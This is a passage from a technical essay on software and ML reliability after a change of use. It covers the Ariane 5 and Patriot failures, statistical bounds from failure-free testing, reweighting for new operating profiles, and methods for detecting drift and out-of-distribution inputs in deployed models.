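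Engineers also have no damage rate factor for software. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), software tends to fail because of a particular combination of events, rather than because a measurable stress has become too high. In each of the two best-known failures after a change of use, however, a single measurable quantity did exceed a limit, and engineers could have calculated beforehand that it would.

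### Ariane 5 and a number too large for its format

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, used nearly the same software as Ariane 4's. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a part of the software that Ariane 5 did not need.

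One part of Ariane 4's software aligned the sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the feature so that the two rockets' software would match.

One of the alignment values depended on horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. If, hypothetically, the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, it would have fit easily. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value would have reached 50,000, which is too large. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the actual value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

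The computer then shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Like the second lug on the MD-11's engine mount, the backup had the same weakness as the part it was meant to back up. The main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

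Engineers had known that seven values might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed the three either were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity value on Ariane 4, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against a trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

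A ground test could have exposed the fault. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but the specification did not call for this. Engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the original software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

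The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also recommended that every mission-critical device come with a statement of its limits. This last recommendation is probably the most useful for anyone reusing software, because the Ariane 5 team could have compared a stated limit on horizontal velocity with the new trajectory.

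### The Patriot and a timing error that grew by the hour

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the battery had been running for over 100 hours without a restart.

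The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews ran it for longer periods at fixed sites, against Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour.

The system predicted where a target would appear next and ignored radar signals from outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second. To calculate with the time, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, but it could store numbers to a precision of only 24 bits. The conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted, and the loss accumulated until someone restarted the system. GAO gives the effect:

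| Hours of continuous running | Elapsed seconds | Timing error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 28,800 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 72,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 172,800 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 259,200 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the gate had shifted by half its range, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time. In the system's original use, against an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour, a gate of the same size would have taken about 50 hours to shift that far.

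On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was.

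A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have been an adequate temporary measure. Measuring how crews actually used the system would also have helped. US commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israel was able to give its warning only because its commanders had accepted that risk and used the recorders.

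### Moving approved software to a new aircraft

DO-178C, a document from the standards body RTCA, includes guidance for reused aviation software. The FAA accepts it as one way to show that airborne software meets the rules. DO-178C assigns software a level from E up to A according to how much harm a failure could do, and higher levels require more verification.

When approved software moves to a new aircraft, the applicant has to assess the safety of the new installation to establish the software level and the applicable rules. If both are the same as before, unchanged software needs no additional work under the guidance. If the new aircraft needs a higher level, the developer has to supply the missing evidence. If the developer changes the code, engineers must analyse which parts the change affects and verify them again. With a new processor, they must repeat the tests of how hardware and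 software work together.

An applicant who wants credit for the software's service history must also show that the history is relevant. If the old and new operating environments differ, the guidance calls for additional verification.

This would not necessarily have caught a fault like Ariane 5's. The unit did the same job on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so its software level might well have stayed the same. Catching the fault would then have depended on whether the assessors of the new installation compared the two trajectories. Verification checks software against its requirements. Ariane 5's software met its requirements, but they left out the new trajectory. An applicant should therefore list the range of every input on the old and new aircraft before relying on the earlier approval.

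### What a failure-free record shows

Software with a long record of success seems to deserve some credit in a new use. To work out how much, engineers first need to know what the record shows about the old use.

If a system has a probability q of failing on each trial, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. By the same reasoning as in the inspection trial with 29 cracks, setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

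q ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, rounded. After 10,000 failure-free trials, the bound is 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a real example. Testers put the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000. If there are no failures in 5,000 tests, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.09% at 99% confidence, just below the claimed 0.1%.

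The formula requires independent trials and a reliable way of recognising failures. The trials must also match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. If the use changes, earlier trials no longer match the profile, even if the software stays the same.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

No feasible amount of testing can show that the most critical software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure.

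| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, with no failures allowed. Testing faster than real time helps for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight control computer may process ten or more inputs a second.

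Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of evidence. They did not regard the aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as unreasonable, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

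Service records have the same limitation. If those 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years without a software failure, the record would support a failure rate of about 1 in 30 million hours. That is still more than 30 times the required rate, and by then most of the aircraft would be near retirement.

Computers are now much faster, so developers can simulate far more operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit for all software. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, still says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are often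 wrong.

In practice, regulators approve critical software largely based on how its developers wrote and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini criticised DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Its defenders replied that if nobody can demonstrate that probability, it is right to certify software without it. They have a point about feasibility, but evidence of good development practice does not establish how often software will fail. That evidence also does not automatically apply to a new use, because the developers checked the software against the old requirements.

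### When rain becomes ten times as common

Suppose an automated system completed those 10,000 failure-free trials with 2% of them in rain, and its owner then moves it to a region where rain makes up 20% of use. The bound of 0.03% no longer applies, but engineers can calculate separate bounds for rain and clear weather and combine them in the new proportions.

| | Clear weather | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
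| Failure-free trials | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Separate 95% bound on the failure rate | 0.031% | 1.5% | |
| Share of new use | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Contribution to the combined bound | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.32% |

The combined bound is about ten times the original, and its confidence level is lower. Each separate bound holds with 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

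Bishop and Povyakalo developed a method that restores the joint confidence to 95%. Instead of assuming the worst in rain and in clear weather at once, it asks which combination of failure rates would do the most harm in the new use while still leaving a 5% chance of the failure-free record. When there are at least a few trials of each kind, a simple formula gives a cautious answer:

bound = 3 × the largest value of (share of new use ÷ number of trials)

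For clear weather, the value in brackets is 0.8/9,800, or about 0.00008. For rain, it is 0.2/200, or 0.001, so the bound is 0.3% at 95% joint confidence. The bound would be the same with only 1,000 trials in the new proportions, 200 in rain and 800 in clear weather. The other 9,000 clear-weather trials no longer improve it.

By the same calculation, 1,800 more failure-free trials in rain would bring the rain total to 2,000 and return the bound to 0.03%, so the owner doesn't need 10,000 new trials in mixed weather. An owner who expects the mix to change could run the extra trials in advance. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, testers had tried one rare kind of demand only 6 times in 3,000 tests. If that kind rose from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the bound would rise from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind would keep the bound at about 0.22% or less, even if a different kind of demand became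 more common by the same amount.

Splitting the trials by weather works only if each category is reasonably uniform. If the 200 trials took place in drizzle and the new region has downpours, the calculation would treat them as the same condition. The bound would look cautious but would include no evidence from downpours.

### Reweighting and effective sample size

Statisticians often adjust old data to a new mix of conditions by weighting each result by its category's new share divided by its old share. Here each trial in rain gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each trial in clear weather gets 0.80/0.98 = 0.816. If the system had failed occasionally, the weighted failures would give an estimate of the new failure rate.

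A few heavily weighted trials make such an estimate less certain. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted trials that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 10,000. Their squares add up to 200 × 100 + 9,800 × 0.666, or about 26,530. The effective sample size is therefore 100,000,000 ÷ 26,530, or about 3,770.

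Putting this number into the earlier formula would give a bound of 3/3,770, or 0.08%, which is far too optimistic. Suppose the system fails in 0.4% of trials in rain and never in clear weather. Its failure rate in the new region would be 0.08%, equal to that bound, yet it would have a 45% chance of getting through 200 trials in rain without failing. The bound would therefore hold with about 55% confidence instead of 95%. The effective sample size is a useful measure of how uneven the weights are, but the cautious bound depends on the 1,000 trials that fit the new mix.

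Neither number helps with conditions that nobody has tested. If 1% of the new use is in snow and there were no trials in snow, there are no snow results to reweight, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. A system that fails every time it snows could have the same failure-free record, so the bound cannot be below 1%, however many trials there were in other weather. Ariane 5 was in this position, because a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have shown how the software handled a value that none of them could reach.

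Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusted a program's reliability bound according to how often each segment of its code runs in the new use. This can identify code that rarely ran in the old use. It would probably have missed the Ariane 5 fault, though, because the new flight changed a value inside alignment code that had also run on Ariane 4 flights.

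### Conservative Bayesian methods

Engineers usually have evidence about a system besides its test results, such as an analysis of its code or the success of similar systems. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But engineers can seldom justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be too optimistic.

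Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the engineer can defend. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* how to find the worst result among all the priors that fit those partial beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure rate is no higher than 0.01% and has no view about the remaining 10%. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next trial is about 10%, because the system might always fail if the assessor is wrong. After 1,000 failure-free trials, that chance falls to about 0.014%, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then.

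Much of this improvement comes from the assessor's initial confidence. If a change of use cut that confidence from 90% to 50%, the same 1,000 trials would give a worst case of about 0.038%. The assessor therefore has to justify that confidence again for the new conditions rather than copy it from the old safety case.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), from the University of Warwick, applies the approach to autonomous vehicles that move to a new area. Its method combines a weighted amount of the old evidence with the new evidence and an uncertain belief that the new area is no worse than the old one. Assessors currently often either reuse all of the old evidence or discard it. As a simplified example without priors, suppose 10,000 old trials count at a tenth of their value and the vehicle has completed 2,000 new ones. The total is equivalent to 3,000 trials, which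 gives a bound of 0.1%. The new trials alone would give 0.15%, and counting the old trials in full would give 0.025%.

Giving a past record partial credit is sensible when there is good reason to think the old and new operating conditions are alike. But the weight it gets is a judgement that can be badly wrong. The Ariane engineers would probably have given the Ariane 4 record a high weight, since they considered the units already qualified.

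Road trials may not be independent, for example when a vehicle keeps passing the same junction in similar traffic. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a large effect on the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when the earlier evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, because a long series of successes may also mean that each run closely resembles the last.

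Poor records can weaken the evidence too. An assessor may know that a vehicle's software failed twice but not which of two kinds each failure was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible split (none and two, one and one, two and none) and using the lowest. An owner who expects to reuse a service record should therefore log the conditions and type of each failure from the beginning.

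### Estimating performance by situation

Machine learning components, such as the software that detects pedestrians for an automated car, make too many errors to have a failure-free record, so the question is how their performance varies between situations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, into situations such as rain at night. They keep a separate estimate for each situation and combine the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

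The method was tested on the object detector YOLOv12, using 10,000 annotated driving images. In this table, recall is the share of people in the images that the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

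Only 22 of the almost 25,000 observations that make the overall figure look precise were in fog at dawn or dusk. If those conditions rose to 10% of use and recall elsewhere stayed at 65%, overall recall would drop to about 61%. The larger problem is that the detector would miss about three in four people in those conditions.

The evidence here already justifies more than the further testing that Herd and colleagues consider necessary. Even with this small sample, a detector with 65% recall would be very unlikely to find only 5 of 22 people, unless most of them were in the same few difficult images. It would be safer to restrict the system's use in fog until there is more data.

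The method handles very small samples by adding an assumed starting estimate, equivalent here to one success and one failure, so 5 out of 22, or 23%, becomes 25% in the table. The only observation of a truck in fog at night was a miss, and the method gave an estimated recall of 33%, most of which comes from the starting estimate. With no observations, the result would be 50%, which is no evidence about the detector. The method reports the uncertainty alongside each estimate, so an engineer can see which ones depend mostly on the starting estimate, as long as the uncertainty is passed on with the percentage.

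Dividing the data also creates new sources of error. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, and many would have few observations or none. Mislabelled weather distorts estimates most where data are scarce. If someone wrongly filed 22 typical clear-day observations under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall there would rise from 25% to about 43%.

Even with accurate estimates for each situation, the owner needs to know how often each one currently occurs. An owner who knows that rain has risen from 2% to 20% of use can recalculate the bound and order more tests in rain, but noticing the rise requires someone to monitor the inputs.

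## Detecting drift in a deployed AI model

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to correct answers, that can make the model less accurate. An owner who monitors the inputs would notice a change such as more rain, but a model can also become less accurate while its inputs look the same as before.

### Three kinds of change

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three changes, where x is the input and y is the correct answer.

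- In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but each input still has the same chance of each answer, p(y|x). This happens when a camera system trained on daytime images starts working at night.
- In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, so p(y) changes, but the inputs that go with each answer, p(x|y), stay the same. A disease may spread, for example, without any change in its symptoms.
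- In a concept shift, the mix of inputs stays the same, but the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), changes.

Suppose a hospital's model flags a patient as ill whenever the result of a certain blood test is high. The table shows hypothetical figures for 1,000 patients at approval and after each change. In the last column, the disease raises the test result less often than before, and a new medicine raises it in healthy people.

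| | At approval | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 400 | 350 | 200 |
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 350 | 400 | 200 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 40 | 80 | 30 | 100 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 89% | 89% | 80% |

Until doctors confirm who is ill, the hospital can see only how many patients the model flags. It would notice the covariate and label shifts but could not tell them apart, even though the covariate shift mainly adds false alarms and the label shift mainly adds missed patients. The concept shift does the most harm, but the hospital would not notice it because the number of flagged patients stays at 200. A change in the number flagged can also be harmless. For example, if high results became half as common and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to 93.5%.

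Correct answers are often unavailable while a model is in use. Engineers therefore track changes in its inputs and predictions instead, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

The most direct check is to calculate how far live inputs have moved from the training inputs. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average movement needed to turn one set of values into the other. If the training readings for a blood test are 180, 200 and 220 and the live readings are 190, 215 and 240, the distance is (10 + 15 + 20) ÷ 3 = 15.

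Two samples always differ a little, so engineers also need to know how large a distance could arise by chance. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) estimated this for a simulated convoy of automated vehicles that read speed limit signs. They calculated the distance between a new image and the training images separately for red, green and blue, then resampled the data many times and counted how often chance produced a distance at least as large. If that happened in at most 1% of resamples for any colour, the vehicle stopped relying on the sign and switched to a simpler cruise control mode.

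With this threshold, a familiar image has about a 1% chance of a false alarm for each colour, or between 1% and 3% overall. A vehicle that read 100 signs an hour would leave normal operation unnecessarily one to three times an hour.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes two other ways to detect drift. Engineers can train a second model to tell old data from new. If it is right only half the time on equal numbers of each, it has found no difference. They can also train a network to compress and rebuild the original inputs, then check whether it rebuilds live inputs less accurately.

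Clalit Health Services in Israel used a model to predict which chronically ill patients were likely to need hospital care. In March 2023 it changed its testing kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the monitoring system detected a shift in the readings in mid-2023. The new kit probably changed both how common a given reading was and what it meant, but the monitor could detect only the change in how common it was. Someone at Clalit had ordered the new kits, so a rule that laboratories must tell the model's owners about such changes would have alerted them sooner than any statistical test.

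The delay in detecting drift depends heavily on how much data the test needs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. In a simulated rise in the share of male patients, 500 images were too few to detect any of the increases tested, but 4,000 were enough to detect a 40% increase. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would need 20 days to collect 4,000, and one that takes 40 a day would need 100 days.

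Kore and colleagues also studied the arrival of Covid-19. Their test detected it late, and the model's overall performance had barely changed. The alarm was not evidence of harm, but they still consider such alarms useful as a prompt to re-evaluate the model. That is reasonable if re-evaluation takes little effort.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from a larger medical experiment. The researchers used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They compared the model's outputs on original and newer patients, including over a moving 14-day window. The comparison detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients, including those with respiratory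 disease. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

The same test found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but the moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window can average away a short change, while a short window contains fewer patients and so misses smaller changes.

### Running tests for a rising error rate

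A monitor that runs every day has many chances to be wrong. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate gives three or four false alarms a year. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a way to limit the chance of any false alarm during the model's whole time in service. It tracks errors instead of inputs, and raises an alarm when:

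L > U + ε

U is a cautious upper estimate of the model's error rate before deployment, L is a cautious lower estimate of its average error rate since deployment, and ε is the increase the owner will tolerate. Suppose the model was wrong in 8% of 2,000 test cases. A standard formula adds √(ln(1/0.025) ÷ (2 × 2,000)), or 3 percentage points, for uncertainty, so U is 11%. If ε is 2 points, the alarm sounds when L passes 13%. If U and L each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

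The drawback is delay, because L depends on the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate jumps from 8% to 20% after 100 good days, the average takes another 71 days to reach 13%, even with perfect measurement. After 1,000 good days, it takes 714. Because a long record of success slows detection, an owner who uses this test should restart the average from time to time, accepting a higher risk of false alarms.

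An older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, avoids this problem:

score today = the larger of 0 and (score yesterday + errors today − k)

If doctors check 100 cases a day, the owner might set k at 14, halfway between the normal 8 errors and the 20 that would be serious, and raise an alarm when the score passes 20. On normal days the score stays near 0. After errors jump to 20 a day, it rises by about 6 a day and passes 20 on about the fourth day, no matter how long the model had worked well. But chance will eventually push the score past any such threshold, so engineers state the average time between false alarms instead of a lifetime limit.

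Both tests need correct answers, which may be expensive to obtain. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number required by using another model's provisional answers for most cases, then correcting for its mistakes. Suppose the error rate on 10,000 unchecked cases is 10% when measured against the provisional answers. On 200 cases that experts have checked, the rate measured the same way is 11%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding the 3-point difference to the 10% gives an estimate of 13%. This works only if the checked cases are a random sample. If doctors check mainly cases that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong.

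### Scoring one input at a time

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input separately, so it can raise an alarm immediately. A common score, the maximum softmax probability, is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class. If a model trained on cats and dogs gives an image a 55% chance of being a cat and a 45% chance of being a dog, the score is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the image because its score is lower.

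The Mahalanobis distance instead uses the features that the network extracts from an image:

d² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the list of features, m is their average for the nearest class, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Accounting for how features vary together lets the measure detect unusual combinations. It is not rare for a man to be 190 cm tall or for a woman to weigh 50 kg, but a person with both measurements is unusual.

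Engineers might set a detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of familiar inputs. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of them, then 10,000 inputs produce 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend specifying both the detection rate and the false alarm rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

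Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's outputs or features to detect unfamiliar inputs. A low softmax score means that the model can't decide between the classes it knows, which also happens with a blurry photo of a cat. A model trained on cats and dogs may also be very confident that an aeroplane is one or the other, because it only learned features that separate the two. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance was higher for a dog than for an image from a familiar class only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

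*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) accepts that no method can have a uniform guarantee for every case, but shows that detection is often possible under a weaker guarantee, which may explain why it works in practice. This is a good reason to keep using detectors, but it does not help a network that never learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat. An owner should test a detector on the kinds of unfamiliar input the new use is likely to bring.

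### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Some monitors try to detect only the shifts that make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do this by measuring disagreement. Their method, D3M, has four steps:

1. Developers train a model that can produce many alternative sets of answers to the same inputs, all plausible given its training.
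2. They draw many small batches of familiar data and record, for each batch, the largest share of inputs on which any alternative set disagrees with the model's main answers.
3. They set a threshold that only a chosen share of familiar batches exceed, such as 10%.
4. In service, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

If the threshold is 14% and one alternative set disagrees on 9 of 50 new inputs, or 18%, the monitor raises an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a monitor that checked one batch a day would raise a false alarm about every ten days. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the method detected shifts that were known to reduce accuracy:

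| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs collected slightly differently | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied widely between repeated runs, which probably explains why detection seems to get worse with 20 inputs. A hospital using small batches of such records could not rely on an early alarm.

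The method did better at ignoring harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital data from before 2018 and monitored it in six-month periods afterwards. The patients changed but accuracy hardly fell, and the monitor raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy dropped and the monitor detected it.

However, D3M can't detect the concept shift in the blood test example, because it calculates disagreement from the inputs alone, and those did not change. Any other method that uses only inputs has the same limitation, so an owner still needs correct answers for at least a sample of cases.

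### Flight tests of an operational design domain monitor

A monitor can also check whether a system is inside its operational design domain. This usually means comparing simple sensor readings with fixed limits, so the check is immediate.

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center tested runtime monitoring on a drone that stood in for an air taxi and used an image detector to look for people on the landing site. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) limited the operational design domain to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts up to 10 degrees and marked areas of one airfield. They based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement.

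In October 2022 they made twelve flights over mannequins and deliberately went outside the limits on some flights. They chose 587 of the 6,993 images at random and labelled them by hand.

| | All flights | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

The difference is large, but the flights outside the domain exceeded its limits by a wide margin. The only flight above the 50-metre height limit, for example, was at 80 metres, and the tilted cameras were at 45 degrees. The results therefore support having limits but do not show that these limits are in the right place. A flight at 60 metres would have helped to show whether the height limit was too strict. Even inside the domain, the detector missed more than one mannequin in eight, so a pilot could not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the site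 was clear.

For the last flight, the engineers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it stayed within the limits for height, speed and tilt. A separate monitor measured four properties of each image. Brightness, colour saturation and entropy (how varied the pixels are) looked much the same as on other flights. Only the measure of edges showed the blur. Its maximum was 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on all the other flights.

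Any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. But a smooth, clean surface also has few edges, so the false alarm rate could be higher elsewhere. A stricter threshold should make the remaining detections more reliable, but it leaves the pilot without the detector more often.

### Conditions that people do not think to list

The taped lens illustrates a wider objection from Ryan and McDermid. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, they argue that engineers describe a domain in human terms, such as road layout and weather, while a neural network responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. Fog that is hard for a driver may be easy for the network, which may instead be confused by a harmless picture. In their example, a detector mistook street art on a building for a bus. They worry that a more detailed human description would mostly create false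 confidence.

Hodge and colleagues similarly distinguish the stated domain from the part of it that the model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the stated domain, while a rare European sign is inside it. The model may still not recognise the European sign if only a few training images included it, and a monitor that checks location and weather would not raise an alarm.

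Ryan and McDermid propose probing the network to find out where it really works, then translating the result into terms that safety engineers can use. They admit they are unsure whether this is feasible.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, offer a more practical alternative, which builds the domain from recorded conditions instead of an expert's list of limits. Each recorded point gives nearby conditions a closeness score between 0 and 1, and the method combines the scores:

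closeness = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Suppose engineers have data from heights of 20, 30 and 40 metres, and the closeness score for each height falls to 0.61 at a distance of 5 metres and 0.01 at 15 metres. The combined closeness is then about 0.85 for a height of 35 metres and about 0.01 for 55 metres. The engineers set the threshold based on the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they accept 5%, they choose the value that about 5% of held-out valid conditions fall below.

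This method handles combinations of conditions better than separate limits do. If the data include low flights in rain and high flights in sunshine, it can exclude high flights in rain. It addresses the complaint about badly drawn limits better than the one about missing quantities, because people still choose which quantities to record. A domain built from height and weather would have accepted the flight with tape on the lens.

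Operating conditions still need to be described in human terms because a pilot can obey a height limit but not a limit on a network's internal features. It is sensible to give the operator stated limits and also check the images separately.

### How drift differs from fatigue

Drift in a deployed model differs from mechanical fatigue in several ways, although both can follow a change of use and both call for monitoring.

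| | Fatigue in a metal part | Drift around a fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The metal | The inputs or the correct answers |
| If the old conditions return | The damage remains | The old accuracy returns |
| Basis for prediction | Measured curves for the material | No general curve |
| Warning before failure | Often a detectable crack | Sometimes none |
| Meaning of an alarm | The part is damaged | The data differ, perhaps harmlessly |

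A fixed model does not accumulate damage with use. A year of unfamiliar images does not make it worse at familiar ones, so its hours in service cannot be used to estimate its remaining life. Retraining, however, changes the model itself and may need approval in a regulated product.

The lack of a curve relating drift to lost accuracy has the greatest practical effect. Engineers can calculate a damage rate factor for a wing because tests have measured how much damage each load does. In the blood test example, doubling the number of high results lowers accuracy by 3 points, halving it raises accuracy by 1.5, and the concept shift lowers accuracy by 12 without changing the inputs. An owner therefore can't convert a drift score into a remaining life or an inspection interval.

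Drift can also be sudden. Inspectors may get several chances to find a slowly growing crack, but a new testing kit can alter every reading at once. Owners should evaluate planned changes, such as a new kit, before they happen.

An input alarm is only a reason to look further, whereas a crack found in an inspection shows that the part needs attention. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent detection methods for not being linked to any response procedure. A good first response is to get correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and compare the model's outputs with them. About 400 cases would be enough to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 20%.

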